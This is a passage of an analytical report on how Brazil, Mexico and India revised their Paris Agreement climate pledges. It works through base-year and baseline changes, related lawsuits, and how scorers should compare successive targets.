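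That last argument holds only if the better method leaves estimates for later years roughly unchanged. If the new method found a third more emissions in every year, emissions that the old method measured at 1.2 billion tonnes in 2030 would come out at 1.6 billion, and Brazil would have been right to keep the 43%. Observatório do Clima did not estimate how much the new method adds to recent years, so some of the 0.4 billion could be a difference in measurement. But Rainforest Foundation Norway reports that emissions had already fallen to 1.3 billion tonnes by 2010, using the same inventory that gave 2.8 billion for 2005. The 2020 pledge therefore allowed about 0.3 billion tonnes more than Brazil emitted in 2010, with both figures in the new accounting.

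Brazil had done something similar before with its 2020 target. It first promised a cut of 36–39% below a business-as-usual projection of 2.7 billion tonnes. The law that enacted the target at the end of 2010 kept the percentages but raised the projection to 3.2 billion, according to Climate Action Tracker's *Brazil*.

### Different estimates of the loosening

| Account | Loosening | What the figure measures |
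|---|---|---|
| Observatório do Clima | 0.4 billion tonnes | The 2030 limit, with land use |
| Climate Action Tracker | Over 0.4 billion | The 2025 and 2030 limits, recalculated without land use |
| UNEP | 0.3 billion (range 0.15–0.4) | The 2030 limit, median of modelling studies |
| Rainforest Foundation Norway | 3.4 billion | All the extra emissions over ten years |

Observatório do Clima subtracted one limit from the other. Climate Action Tracker's *Brazil* calculates the limit for all emissions, then subtracts the government's projection of land-use emissions to get the limit for energy, farming, industry and waste. If the analysts subtract the same projection from the old and new limits, the difference between them is still about 0.4 billion. In the sectors it rates, the tracker found that Brazil could emit 27% more in 2030 than in 2016, when it ratified the treaty.

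UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2021* (2021) has a lower central figure, and its table does not explain the spread. One likely cause is that some groups leave out land use. ISIpedia's *Short introduction on Brazil's emissions* applies the 43% cut directly to the other sectors and gets a limit of 0.5 billion tonnes for 2030. The inventory revision came mostly from land use, so a group using this method would find little loosening. Some modellers may also have used a higher figure for 2005 all along, in which case the official revision would have changed their results less. UNEP also used older conversion factors for methane and other gases. The top of its range matches the Brazilian network's estimate.

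Rainforest Foundation Norway's figure looks much larger because it adds up the extra emissions allowed each year. If both paths start from the same point in 2020 and run in straight lines through the 2025 and 2030 limits, the total gap between them is about 3.5 billion tonnes, so the estimate is reasonable. The cumulative total is also the most relevant figure for warming, because carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere. But the difference in the target year is enough to judge whether the pledge became weaker.

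### From 43% to 53%, and back to the same limit

Brazil revised its 2030 pledge twice more. Talanoa (2023), a Brazilian climate policy institute, converted every version into tonnes. The table gives its results for 2030 in billions of tonnes.

| Pledge | 2005 emissions | Cut by 2030 | 2030 limit | Change from previous version | Change from 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2.10 | 43% | 1.20 | – | – |
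| 2020 | 2.84 | 43% | 1.62 | +0.42 | +0.42 |
| 2022 | 2.56 | 50% | 1.28 | −0.34 | +0.08 |
| 2023 | 2.56 | 53% | 1.20 | −0.08 | 0 |

In April 2022 the Bolsonaro government raised the pledged cut to 50%. By then Brazil had published a fourth inventory that lowered its 2005 emissions figure to 2.56 billion tonnes. The new limit was much tighter than the one in the 2020 pledge but still looser than the 2015 one. The Brazilian Report called the new pledge a dud, and the Climate Action Tracker (2022) initially judged that Brazil had not gone beyond its first pledge.

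The government's higher percentage accounts for 0.20 billion tonnes of the 0.34 billion reduction, and the lower base in the new inventory accounts for the other 0.14 billion, since half of the old 2.84 billion base would have been 1.42 billion. The 2025 limit fell from 1.79 to 1.61 billion entirely because of the new inventory, as the government left that cut at 37%. A scorer who objects to the loosening in 2020 can't give Brazil credit for this tightening.

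The 2022 pledge also shows a weakness in comparing each pledge only with the one before it. Under Article 4.3, each pledge should go beyond the "then current" one, which in 2022 was the weakened pledge. Brazil passed that test in both 2022 and 2023, but the two improvements only returned its 2030 limit to its original level. It would be better to compare each new pledge with both the previous pledge and the tightest limit the country has ever pledged for the same target year.

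In 2023 the government of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva corrected the target, restoring limits of 1.32 billion tonnes for 2025 and 1.20 billion for 2030. It now stated the target in tonnes and derived the percentages from them. Talanoa's *Brazilian NDC with corrected targets for 2025 and 2030* (2023) points out that the higher percentage, 53.1%, reflects the newer inventory and no extra effort. The institute welcomed the switch to tonnes because it seems to rule out "climate pedaladas", retroactive adjustments to emissions data that make progress look better than it is. (In Brazilian politics, a *pedalada* is an accounting trick that hides a budget problem.) It also criticized the government for not holding a public consultation.

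### Two lawsuits

On 13 April 2021, six young activists from Engajamundo and Fridays for Future Brazil sued the federal government and two of Bolsonaro's ministers in São Paulo over the 2020 pledge. They asked the court to annul it, according to The Daily Star's *Young climate activists sue Brazil over ‘carbon trick’*, and argued that the Paris Agreement allows countries only to raise their ambition. The court refused an urgent injunction, according to Souchet's *Six Youths v. Minister of Environment and Others* (2025), so the case did not suspend the pledge.

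University College Cork's *Six Youths v. Minister of Environmental Affairs* dates the court's decision to 7 June 2024. About seven months earlier, the government had restored the 2015 limits, undoing the loosening that the activists had sued over. Observatório do Clima also challenged the 2020 pledge in a separate suit. The federal government declined a conciliation hearing in that suit, and in May 2022 the court refused to combine it with the activists' case, according to the Climate Litigation Database.

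### The 2035 range

Brazil submitted its next pledge in November 2024, at the COP29 conference in Baku. The pledge was to cut net emissions by 59–67% below 2005 levels by 2035, to between 850 million and 1.05 billion tonnes (Government of Brazil, 2024). The base is again 2.56 billion tonnes, so the scorer can compare this pledge directly with the corrected one for 2030.

It is safer to score the pledge at 59%, the looser end of the range, because Brazil has said that it may sell emissions reductions within the range to other countries. Climate Action Tracker's *1.5°C-compatible climate action and targets* (2025) reads 59% as the part that Brazil will deliver for itself. At 59%, the limit falls by 150 million tonnes between 2030 and 2035, or 30 million a year, compared with 24 million a year between 2025 and 2030. The new pledge is therefore stronger in tonnes and slightly faster in pace,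 even at the looser end. Política por Inteiro's *Brazil’s NDC paves the way for transition away from fossil fuel* (2024) calculated that the full range is 39–50% below 2019 emissions and judged that this falls short of the global stocktake.

The verdict is less clear when land use is excluded. The tracker's latest estimate for the other sectors is 1,275 million tonnes in 2030 and 1,134–1,328 million in 2035. At the upper end of the 2035 range, emissions from those sectors could grow slightly while the total falls, with forests making up the difference.

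Brazil also went back to stating its target mainly as a percentage, with the equivalent in tonnes. If a future inventory put 2005 emissions back at 2.84 billion tonnes, a 59% cut would allow 1.16 billion tonnes instead of 1.05 billion. The government would then face the same choice as in 2020.

### Restating the old pledge first

Scorers can make the same mistake when they change their own methods. In 2021 the Climate Action Tracker changed how it calculated Brazil's fair share. Its published rating of the first pledge, under the old method, was "Insufficient", and its rating of the 2020 pledge, under the new method, was "Critically insufficient". Comparing these ratings mixes the methods and suggests a fall of two classes. The analysts also rated each pledge under the other method. The fall was one class under the old method, from "Insufficient" to "Highly insufficient", and three under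 the new method, from "Almost sufficient" to "Critically insufficient".

The tracker's latest page on Brazil is less careful and makes an unchanged limit look much weaker. Both pledges allow 1.2 billion tonnes in total in 2030, but the page lists the limit without land use as 890 million tonnes under the first pledge and 1,275 million under the 2023 version. The analysts explain in the text that they recalculated the 2030 target after the government published a plan for its forests to absorb 75 million tonnes more than they release that year, which leaves more room for other sectors. Applying that plan to the first pledge as well would have given 1,275 million in both columns. The higher number does show that Brazil plans to cut its other emissions more slowly than the analysts had assumed.

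A scorer should restate the old pledge in the new definitions before comparing the two. The scorer takes the tonnes that the old pledge allowed when the government made it and calculates what percentage cut from the new base would allow the same amount. If the new method also changes how emissions in the target year will be measured, the scorer must first convert those tonnes to the new method. Brazil's old pledge becomes a cut of about 58% from the new base, but the government offered 43%.

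## Mexico 2020: a raised projection and a court that suspended the pledge

Mexico updated its climate pledge on 30 December 2020, three weeks after Brazil had kept its percentages and applied them to a larger base year. The update, SEMARNAT's *Nationally Determined Contributions* (2020), came from the environment ministry. It repeated the two cuts that Mexico had promised in 2015: 22% by 2030 with the country's own resources, and up to 36% if other countries helped. Mexico measures both cuts from a business-as-usual baseline, and the government had raised that baseline in the meantime. Greenpeace sued, and by September 2021 a court had suspended the update. (The first pledge became formal when Mexico joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, so some sources give that year.)

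### Cutting from a projection

Better evidence can improve the estimate of a country's emissions in a base year, because that year is in the past. A business-as-usual baseline estimates what the country would emit if its government did nothing about climate change, and nobody can observe those emissions because the government does act.

Mexican officials started from emissions in 2013. They used data from ministries and industry associations to project what drives emissions in each sector, such as energy use, industrial output and livestock numbers. Projected emissions rise from 709 million tonnes in 2013 to 991 million in 2030, a 40% increase. A 22% cut from 991 million leaves 773 million, which is 9% more than Mexico emitted in 2013. Only the 36% cut would bring emissions below the 2013 level, to 634 million.

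A government that makes such a pledge also produces the projection that determines how much the pledge allows. It can get a generous projection without cheating, since several growth rates are usually defensible. In Mexico's projection, emissions grow by about 14 million tonnes a year up to 2020 and by nearly 20 million a year over the following five years. In the same document, the government cites a severe economic crisis, which would normally lower a forecast of emissions.

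The projection behind the first pledge was 973 million tonnes for 2030. That fits the Climate Action Tracker's finding that the new projection was almost 2% higher, and it reproduces the extra 14 million tonnes that Greenpeace complained of:

- 2015 pledge: 973 × 0.78 = 759 million tonnes
- 2020 pledge: 991 × 0.78 = 773 million tonnes

The conditional limit rose by a little under 12 million tonnes, from 623 to 634 million. To keep both limits unchanged, Mexico would have had to promise cuts of 23.4% and 37.2% from the new projection. The increase is much smaller than Brazil's 400 million tonnes, but at 1.8% of the old limit it exceeds the 1% that de Villafranca Casas and colleagues treated as too small to count when they scored improvements.

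According to Climate Action Tracker's *CAT Climate Target Update Tracker*, Mexico's emissions projections fell slightly for transport, power, and oil and gas, but rose for farming, industry and waste. The largest complication was land use. In the first pledge, land-use emissions stayed constant under business as usual, and land became a small sink if Mexico met its target. In the update, land-use emissions would grow from 21 million tonnes in 2013 to 49 million in 2030, and the government no longer stated how much each sector, including land, would contribute to the cut.

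This omission matters because the tracker's analysts exclude land use from their figures. They assumed that forests would still absorb the amount in the first pledge, and on that assumption the limit for all other sectors rose. They also pointed out that the unconditional limit for those sectors would not change if land use contributed the same percentage as before instead of the same number of tonnes. Their claim that Mexico had lowered its ambition therefore depends partly on a guess, which Mexico could have made unnecessary by adding a column to a table.

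A second uncertainty is measurement, as in Brazil. The officials built the projection on an updated inventory, and if the new methods also raise the emissions that Mexico will report in 2030, part of the 18 million tonnes comes from a change in counting. A higher forecast of economic growth, by contrast, adds real tonnes to what the pledge allows. Conversely, a government whose growth forecast falls has not strengthened its pledge.

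### Scoring the two parts separately

A conditional pledge is only as firm as its conditions. In 2020 the Mexican government named four for going from 22% to 36%:

- more ambition worldwide, led by the richest and highest-emitting countries
- enough money for actual projects, and not only for studies
- easier transfer of technology
- progress towards an international carbon price and tariffs that reflect carbon content

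A donor could supply the money, but no single country can deliver a global carbon price, and no one is responsible for deciding whether the conditions are met. Mexico also promised a cut of "up to" 36%, so a smaller cut would technically meet the pledge. Outsiders can hold the government to the 22% but can hardly hold it to anything more.

Adding or averaging the two parts would hide this difference. There is also a legal reason to keep them separate. Voigt and colleagues note that the treaty calls for each party's "its" highest possible ambition, so a country has to show that it is doing its utmost in the part that does not depend on foreign support, with conditional cuts on top. Their example is Zambia, which offered a 25% cut on its own and 47% with substantial help.

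The Climate Action Tracker rates the two parts separately. Its limits, in millions of tonnes, exclude land use and use older conversion factors for the different gases, so they differ slightly from the figures above.

| | Unconditional (22%) | Conditional (up to 36%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 limit, first pledge | 763 | 625 |
| 2030 limit, 2020 pledge | 774 | 638 |
| Rating of the first pledge | Insufficient | Insufficient |
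| Rating of the 2020 pledge | Highly insufficient | Insufficient |

Raising the unconditional limit by 11 million tonnes moved it down a class because it was close to the border between two classes, while raising the conditional limit by 13 million tonnes did not change its class. A reader who saw only the ratings would conclude that only the unconditional part had weakened.

The Climate Action Tracker introduced domestic pathways in 2021. It now compares the conditional part of Mexico's pledge with the country's domestic pathway and the unconditional part with its fair share. By September 2021 it had rated the unconditional part of the 2020 pledge "Critically insufficient".

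After the court had restored the first pledge, Climate Action Tracker's *Mexico* gave that pledge the same rating. The analysts had also changed a conversion factor, which lowered their estimate of the restored unconditional limit from 763 million tonnes to 757 million. That change of 6 million tonnes came entirely from the tracker, and it is more than half the 11 million tonne loosening that the tracker had criticised. Mexico's own figures still show a loosening, but the tracker's verdict on a difference this small is imprecise.

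(Mexico also promises to cut black carbon, or soot, by 51%, and by 70% with support. The analysts give no extra credit for this because soot mostly comes from the same sources as carbon dioxide, and scientists have no established way to convert one into the other.)

### Greenpeace against the pledge

On 9 March 2021 Greenpeace filed an *amparo*, a Mexican court action that protects people from official acts that violate their constitutional rights. The defendants included the environment ministry and the president. Greenpeace argued that the update broke the principle of non-regression in human rights law, which forbids states from weakening protections they have already given.

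Climate Change Laws of the World, a database of climate legislation and court cases, sets out the steps of the case but describes the 2015 pledge as a 22% cut from 2000 levels. That is wrong. The ministry's 2020 document, which repeats the 2015 commitments, measures them from business as usual, and so did UNEP when it summarised the original pledge in 2015. The mistake probably comes from Mexico's separate long-term goal of halving emissions by 2050, which does start from 2000 levels. A reader who relied on the database would think that Mexico had moved from a fixed historical base to a projection, a much more serious change than the real one. (InforMEA, a UN-run information portal on environmental treaties, carries the same error.)

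Greenpeace objected to the extra 14 million tonnes, the loss of a commitment that emissions would peak by 2026, and the loss of the 2050 goal. The government had dropped the peak year from its list of commitments, but the annex to the update still quotes Mexico's General Law on Climate Change, under which the 22% cut implies a peak by 2026. The peak year therefore remained in Mexican law, although Mexico was no longer clearly promising it to other countries.

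A district judge ruled against Greenpeace on the claim itself on 14 July 2021, and Greenpeace appealed on 30 July. Meanwhile, a higher court, the Eleventh Collegiate Court for administrative matters, was considering whether to suspend the update while the case went on. It did not know about the July ruling because the district court had failed to report it. On 21 September, the higher court suspended the 2020 pledge and put the 2015 commitments back in force. The tracker dates the suspension to October, perhaps because the news came out then.

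The higher court considered the update regressive. According to Carrillo Bañuelos, in *Climate Litigation and Nationally Determined Contributions*, it reasoned that the pledge could be incompatible with the right to a healthy environment and with the Paris Agreement, because it could count as less ambitious than the previous one when it had to go further and reflect the highest possible ambition. The court was deciding on a temporary order, so the claim only had to look plausible. The Mexican press called the suspension "definitive", as in Energía Debate's *Compromisos climáticos de México deben ser más ambiciosos y progresivos*, but in an *amparo* that word describes an order that lasts until the courts decide the case. The Climate Action Tracker therefore reported too early that Greenpeace had won.

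The order did not require the government to write a better pledge, and Greenpeace itself warned officials not to use the suspension as an excuse for doing nothing. Carrillo Bañuelos asks what legal effects such a judgment should have and whether anyone must report it to the UN climate secretariat. The treaty has no procedure for a pledge that a national court has set aside.

On 15 December 2022 the same Collegiate Court rejected Greenpeace's appeal, which ended the case. It held that Greenpeace had not given enough evidence that the pledge was regressive, and had not proved that Mexico could emit up to 14 million tonnes more than under the 2015 targets. Calculating the 14 million takes only simple multiplication, so the hard part was probably showing that the two projections were comparable. The defence could have quoted the tracker's caveat that, depending on land use, the unconditional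 target might not have changed.

### The 2022 pledge

The case had little practical importance by the time of that ruling, because Mexico had submitted a new pledge on 17 November 2022. Enerdata's *Mexico's updated NDC increases its GHG emissions reduction targets* gives the new cuts as 35% unconditionally and 40% with international support. The government kept the projection of 991 million tonnes that Greenpeace had objected to, but the higher percentages more than offset the raised projection. The table shows limits for 2030 in millions of tonnes, including land-use emissions but not the carbon that forests absorb.

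| Pledge | Projection | Unconditional limit | Conditional limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 973 | 759 (22%) | 623 (36%) |
| 2020 | 991 | 773 (22%) | 634 (36%) |
| 2022 | 991 | 644 (35%) | 595 (40%) |

The unconditional limit is 115 million tonnes lower than in the 2015 pledge, which the court had restored, and the conditional limit is 28 million tonnes lower, so both parts are stronger.

However, the new unconditional target includes some conditional cuts. Mexico's own resources will account for at least 30 of the 35 percentage points, and international cooperation and planned clean-energy finance for the other 5, or about 50 million tonnes. If a scorer counts those 5 points as conditional, the unconditional limit becomes 694 million tonnes and the improvement on 2015 shrinks from 115 million to 65 million, which is still a clear strengthening. Scorers should classify each part by what it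 depends on, not by the government's label, since otherwise a government can improve its unconditional score by relabelling conditional cuts.

The 2022 numbers also cast doubt on a claim in the 2020 pledge. There the government had described 22% as the highest ambition possible for Mexico at the time, and supported this by pointing to emissions of 3.7 tonnes per person against a world average of 5. It had put the cuts at about 210 million tonnes unconditionally and a further 137 million with support, a total of 347 million. The unconditional cut in the 2022 pledge is also 347 million tonnes. In under two years, a quantity that Mexico had said it could reach only with foreign money and a global carbon price became something it would mostly do itself. Either Mexico's capabilities had grown very quickly or the 2020 pledge was not its highest possible ambition. (A third possibility is that the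 government in 2022 promised more than it could deliver.)

### Did Mexico have to do better, or only no worse?

Several critics of the 2020 pledge raised objections that did not depend on the 14 million tonnes. WRI's *Statement* held that merely endorsing the 2015 goals again went against the Paris Agreement, and noted that the government had promised two years earlier to enhance its pledge. *Mexico's climate commitments lack ambition*, by the Latin American environmental law organisation AIDA, argued that the pledge fell short of both the treaty and Mexico's climate law.

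*Progression requirements applicable to state action on climate change mitigation* (Mayer 2023) distinguishes two requirements that these criticisms treat as one: a new pledge must make active progress beyond the last one, while an update to an existing pledge must only avoid regression. Mexico's 2020 document was an update with the same target year, so under Mayer's distinction it could lawfully repeat the old limits. Voigt and colleagues argue that progression must mean more than non-regression, because a ban on regression alone would let ambition stay the same indefinitely. But they also state that the duty to submit successive pledges first applied to all parties in the 2025 round, which makes it harder to hold a 2020 update to the stricter requirement.

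If Mayer is right, Mexico complied unless the raised projection loosened the pledge, so the whole legal case depended on an 18-million-tonne increase in a forecast. Scorers can avoid this problem by keeping "repeated" and "weakened" as separate verdicts.

Mayer reviewed the first round of pledges and found that breaches of either requirement would be extremely hard to prove. Governments change the type of target, as South Korea did when it moved to an absolute limit, and how binding it is, as Brazil did when it turned an indicative cut for 2030 into a firm one. They also change the underlying data, and Mayer notes that a state can do this without a new pledge, by reporting emissions figures that shift its baseline.

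A deeper obstacle is that nobody has settled whether progress means more effort by a state or a stronger promised result, or whether to judge either by national or global emissions. Mexico's 2020 pledge was weaker when measured by its result, because the limit rose by 14 million tonnes. It was slightly stronger when measured by the distance between the limit and business as usual, because 22% of a larger projection is a larger cut (218 million tonnes against 214 million). A government defending the pledge could truthfully say that it had promised to cut more. The result is the better measure for a climate tracker, since warming depends on emissions and not on how far they fall below a forecast, but the treaty does not specify this measure.

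### Checking for the highest possible ambition

Voigt and colleagues hold that outsiders can assess the treaty's other standard objectively, and they propose indicators under three headings.

The first is risk. The more serious and foreseeable the harm, the more care a state owes, and scientific uncertainty is a reason for doing more. The second is whether the government examined all its options, covering every gas and sector, and can explain why its target is the highest it could manage. Falling costs widen what is possible, and solar panels have halved in price since 2015. The government should also back its target with national law and enforcement. The third is timing. A state should set out short-, medium- and long-term steps, justify anything it postpones, and check at the end of each period whether its earlier view of what was possible was too cautious.

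Mexico's 2020 pledge does reasonably well on some of these. It covers all the main sectors and gases, it rests on studies of what each sector could do, and the 22% cut is in national law. It does badly on explanation and timing. The government published no sector-by-sector cuts and dropped the 2050 goal. To argue that Mexico had reached its limit, it relied largely on the country's low emissions per person, which is an argument about fairness. The legal backing is also weaker than it looks, because the climate law sets the 22% cut "compared to the baseline", so the emissions it allows rise or fall with the baseline.

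These indicators mostly test whether a government has done the preparatory work and given reasons, and they cannot produce a number. The closest they come is using global 1.5°C pathways, with cuts of 43% by 2030 and 60% by 2035 from 2019 levels, as a strong indicator of what is possible. Mayer objects to this kind of step because, in his view, "highest possible ambition" refers to what a particular state can do, while a pathway worked out backwards from a temperature goal describes what the world needs. He suggests starting from a state's own statements about what is possible and testing whether its conduct is consistent with them. Comparing Mexico's 2020 and 2022 pledges is a test of that kind, and it needs no estimate of Mexico's fair share.

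### Enforceable standards or expectations

Lawyers disagree about how much weight the verb "will" in Article 4.3 can bear. In its advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice read "will" as prescriptive, held that a state's discretion over its pledge is limited, and called the standard of care "stringent". The content of a pledge counts towards compliance, as well as its timely submission. Pledges must become more demanding over time, and each must be capable of making an adequate contribution to the temperature goal.

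On this reading, a weakened pledge breaches the treaty. *States' Obligations in Relation to Nationally Determined Contributions under the Paris Agreement* (Shmakova, 2026) similarly concludes that the negotiating history and recent court opinions indicate that the treaty generally prohibits states from lowering their targets.

Rajamani thinks the court went further than the text allows, although she acted as counsel for Vanuatu in the proceedings and welcomes much of the result. Eleven of the nineteen provisions in Article 4 use "shall", the normal word for an obligation, and negotiators chose these verbs deliberately. Article 4.3 uses "will", and the other two uses of "will" in Article 4 only make predictions, for example that emissions in developing countries will take longer to peak. She therefore reads Article 4.3 as a prediction that carries a strong expectation but no obligation. In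 a 2024 article, Mayer also argues that the provision creates no duty by itself. He thinks its standard helps to interpret duties of care that states already have under other law.

Governments' reactions have not settled the question. Shmakova reports that the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution supporting the opinion by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions, but the 2025 climate conference's decisions did not mention it.

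The dispute makes little practical difference inside the treaty system, because no body there may examine what is in a pledge. The expert teams that review countries' reports may not judge whether a pledge is adequate. The compliance committee took up the cases of 171 parties that had missed the 2025 deadline, but it may not consider the content of what they submit. The global stocktake assesses only collective progress. A country would therefore face a formal procedure for submitting a pledge late, even a strong one, but not for submitting a much weaker pledge on time.

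That leaves national courts, which can enforce the standards through domestic law. The Mexican court did so in 2021 by linking them to the right to a healthy environment. The court's opinion has since made that route easier. In January 2026 the Hague District Court cited the opinion in ruling that Dutch climate policy was unlawful because it did not contribute equitably to limiting warming to 1.5°C. That case concerned a government's overall effort, however, not whether a revised pledge was weaker than the old one.

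The Mexican case suggests that evidence is a bigger obstacle than the verb in Article 4.3. The court that suspended the pledge was willing to treat progression as a legal requirement, but Greenpeace still lost when it had to prove that the new pledge was weaker. The 2025 opinion would have strengthened its legal argument, but Greenpeace would still have lacked the land-use figures, which only the Mexican government could have provided.

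## India 2035: higher numbers, looser limit

India's cabinet approved a new climate pledge on 25 March 2026, more than a year late, according to The Wire's *Cabinet Approves India's Third Climate Targets*. The government submitted it to the UN on 24 April. Brazil and Mexico loosened their limits in 2020 while repeating their old percentages. India raised all three of its headline numbers and kept 2005 as the base year for emissions, but the new pledge requires less each year than the previous pledge did.

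| Target | 2030 pledge (August 2022) | 2035 pledge (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in emissions intensity from 2005 | 45% | 47% |
| Share of power capacity that does not burn fossil fuels | 50% | 60% |
| Extra carbon that forests and trees absorb | 2.5–3 billion tonnes | 3.5–4 billion tonnes |

The first target is unconditional. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* reproduces the official text of the second, in which India promises the capacity "with the help of transfer of technology and low-cost international finance". E3G, a climate think tank, titled its reaction *India NDC 3.0: increased ambition*.

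The forest target appears to have risen most, but the 2030 pledge did not state the year from which it counted. Climate Action Tracker's *India* (2026) counts the old target from 2016 and the new one from 2005, the year given in the new pledge. On that reading the new target is weaker, because at the top of each range the old one is 3 billion tonnes over 14 years, or 214 million a year, and the new one is 4 billion over 30 years, or 133 million a year. If the old target also started in 2005, it came to 120 million a year, and the new one is a slight improvement.

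### What an intensity target allows

Emissions intensity is emissions per unit of GDP, so the limit in tonnes is the allowed intensity times the size of the economy in the target year. Dividing India's 2035 limit by its 2030 limit cancels the 2005 figures and leaves a short formula:

2035 limit ÷ 2030 limit = (1 − r35)/(1 − r30) × (1 + g)^5

Here r35 and r30 are the promised cuts from 2005 levels, and g is yearly economic growth between 2030 and 2035. The first part is 0.53/0.55, or about 0.964, so the move from 45% to 47% would by itself tighten the limit by 3.6% over five years. An economy that grows 6% a year expands by 34% in that time. The limit rises whenever growth exceeds 0.74% a year.

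| Yearly growth | Rise in the limit, 2030–2035 | 2035 limit, starting from 4.8 billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 5.9 billion |
| 6% | 29% | 6.2 billion |
| 8% | 42% | 6.8 billion |

Climate Action Tracker's *2035 NDC* (2026) puts India's emissions limit at 4.8 billion tonnes in 2030 and 6.3 billion in 2035, which is 64% above what India emitted in 2023. These limits imply economic growth of a little over 6% a year. To hold the limit at its 2030 level with 6% growth, India would have had to promise a cut of about 59% in emissions per unit of GDP.

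All of these tonnages are forecasts, because the limit depends on India's GDP in 2035, which nobody can measure yet. The pledge does not name a GDP series or a growth assumption, and the tracker's analysts note that the IMF has questioned how robust India's GDP figures are. If statisticians revise recent GDP upwards, intensity falls and the limit rises, much as Mexico's limit rose with its projection.

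Intensity targets have a serious defence, though. A poor country that pledges a fixed limit on emissions may have to choose between keeping its pledge and an unexpected boom. An intensity target allows more emissions when the economy grows and fewer in a slump, when a fixed limit would become trivially easy to meet. But it leaves other countries less certain how much India will emit.

### Half the previous pace

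India's 2030 pledge also let emissions rise, so a rising limit does not prove that the new pledge is weaker unless it lets emissions rise faster. *Self-defined progression and the limits of the Paris ratchet*, a 2026 paper from the University of Maryland, compares the yearly growth in emissions that the new pledge permits in 2030–2035 with the growth that the old one permitted in 2020–2030. It assumes the same economic growth in both periods and tries rates from 5% to 8%. The new pledge permits faster growth in emissions, and India has to lower its emissions intensity only half as fast as before.

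The formula gives the new pace as 0.74% a year, so the old pace must have been about 1.5%. If the economy grows 6% a year, emissions could rise 5.2% a year under the new pledge, compared with 4.4% at the old pace. India would have needed to pledge a cut of about 49% to keep the old pace.

Using the same growth rate for both periods makes the result reliable. Growth then multiplies both sides of the comparison equally, so a scorer can tell which pledge is looser without trusting any forecast of India's economy. With a high forecast for one period and a low one for the other, a scorer could get either answer.

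The choice of starting point matters more. If intensity had already fallen a lot by 2020, the old pledge required slower cuts in the 2020s. But measured from 2005 to 2030, its 45% cut works out at 2.4% a year, which makes the new pace look even slower by comparison.

The paper accepts that India's pledge satisfies the text of Article 4.3, the treaty's progression clause, because every target went up and the treaty lets each country choose how to measure progress. It concludes that the system "as currently assessed" cannot distinguish such a pledge from real progression, and recommends that the next global stocktake compare the absolute emissions that successive pledges allow. This criticism applies to the official process. Outside trackers can already convert the targets to tonnes and calculate the change of pace from India's own numbers.

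### China's reference point and the EU's boundary

The same paper finds related problems in the 2035 pledges of China and the European Union. It attributes China's to the reference chosen for the target, and the EU's to the choice of what to count.

China's president, Xi Jinping, announced on 24 September 2025 that emissions would fall 7–10% below their peak by 2035, according to *Global climate governance remains resilient under Trump 2.0*. The government has not specified the level of the peak, and a higher peak would allow higher emissions in 2035. A 10% cut allows 12.6 billion tonnes if emissions peak at 14 billion, and 13.5 billion if they peak at 15 billion. A later revision of the inventory could also raise the allowed level, as happened with Brazil's base year, though no government would burn extra coal for that purpose. Researchers at PBL call the emissions implied by the Chinese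 and Indian pledges highly uncertain because China's depend on an unspecified peak and India's on economic growth.

An absolute cut is still a firmer promise than China's earlier intensity targets, but a scorer can't yet calculate how many tonnes of emissions it allows.

The EU's promise to cut emissions 66.25–72.5% below 1990 levels has a fixed and well-documented base year, but the total is net, meaning it subtracts the carbon that forests and land absorb. Suppose that in the base year a region's factories, farms and vehicles emitted 100 units and its forests absorbed 6, a net total of 94. A net cut of 66.25% leaves about 32 units. If the forests still absorb 6 units in the target year, the other sectors may emit 38, but if the forests absorb 12, they may emit 44. Counting more removals, or carbon credits bought from abroad, therefore loosens the limit on all other emissions without changing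 the percentage.

The width of the EU's range also matters, because at the lower end the EU promises steady progress but no acceleration. That end lies exactly on a straight line from the EU's existing target, a 55% cut by 2030, to net zero in 2050. As with Brazil's range, the lower end is safer to score. On PBL's comparison with countries' own net-zero goals, it is better than India's or China's pledge, since both countries would have to speed up considerably after 2035 to reach their goals.

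### The case for India's pledge

Mongabay India's *Rethinking India's climate plan through equity, delivery and intent* (2026), a commentary defending India, argues that measuring every country against one temperature goal ignores development needs, historical responsibility and the shortage of climate finance. It also points to India's record of delivery despite inadequate support from abroad. The Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian research and advocacy group, welcomed the pledge as a commitment to climate multilateralism, according to Down To Earth's *India unveils new UN climate target*.

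Emissions per person are the strongest part of this case. Brophy and Kooroshy, analysts at the financial-data company LSEG, put India's at roughly a third of the EU's and a quarter of China's. Even if India emitted the full 6.3 billion tonnes its 2035 limit allows, that would be about 4 tonnes for each of some 1.55 billion people, around half the current EU figure. The treaty also allows India to pledge in this form. Under it, developed countries should set absolute targets, while developing ones are only encouraged to move towards them over time.

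Whether the pledge is a fair share depends on the rule for dividing emissions among countries. PBL tested the G20's pledges against three such rules. India's pledge is consistent with 1.5°C under the rule that divides the remaining carbon budget by population after counting past emissions. China's and Türkiye's pledges also meet this rule. China emits four times as much per person as India, which suggests the rule is lenient, and PBL cautions that its results depend heavily on the starting year for counting past emissions. No G20 pledge meets the rule based on ability to pay. The Climate Action Tracker, which combines several approaches, puts India's fair share for 2035 close to its 2023 emissions (3.5 billion tonnes in one part of the page and 3.9 billion in another) and rates the unconditional target "Insufficient".

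But equity is about how high India's limit should be. It does not explain why the required pace should halve, and a country with a generous fair share can still tighten its pledge within that share. A scorer can accept the commentary's whole argument about the level and still record that the pledge requires less effort per year. The level also matters for the climate, because Brophy and Kooroshy expect India to contribute more to the growth of world emissions between 2025 and 2035 than any other country.

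### Targets that existing policies already meet

The Climate Action Tracker's main complaint is that India would meet the new targets under current policies. It estimates that India's emissions intensity will be 47–49% below the 2005 level by 2030, which would meet the 2035 target five years early, and 54–60% below it by 2035. Emissions in 2035 would then be about 4.9–5.5 billion tonnes, while the target would allow 6.3 billion.

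The capacity target has the same problem. India reached its old target of 50% non-fossil capacity in July 2025, about five years early, and the analysts expect 63–64% by 2030 and about 70% by 2035. The new 60% target is conditional on foreign finance, though India is on course to exceed it under present policies. Capacity is also an imperfect measure, because a solar farm produces power for fewer hours than a coal plant of the same size, so the non-fossil share of India's electricity is much smaller than its share of capacity.

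The pledge would count as "did not increase ambition" under the tracker's older classification. PBL agrees that India's target is looser than its policies, but this is weak confirmation because PBL takes its policy projections from a report it published jointly with NewClimate Institute, one of the two groups behind the tracker.

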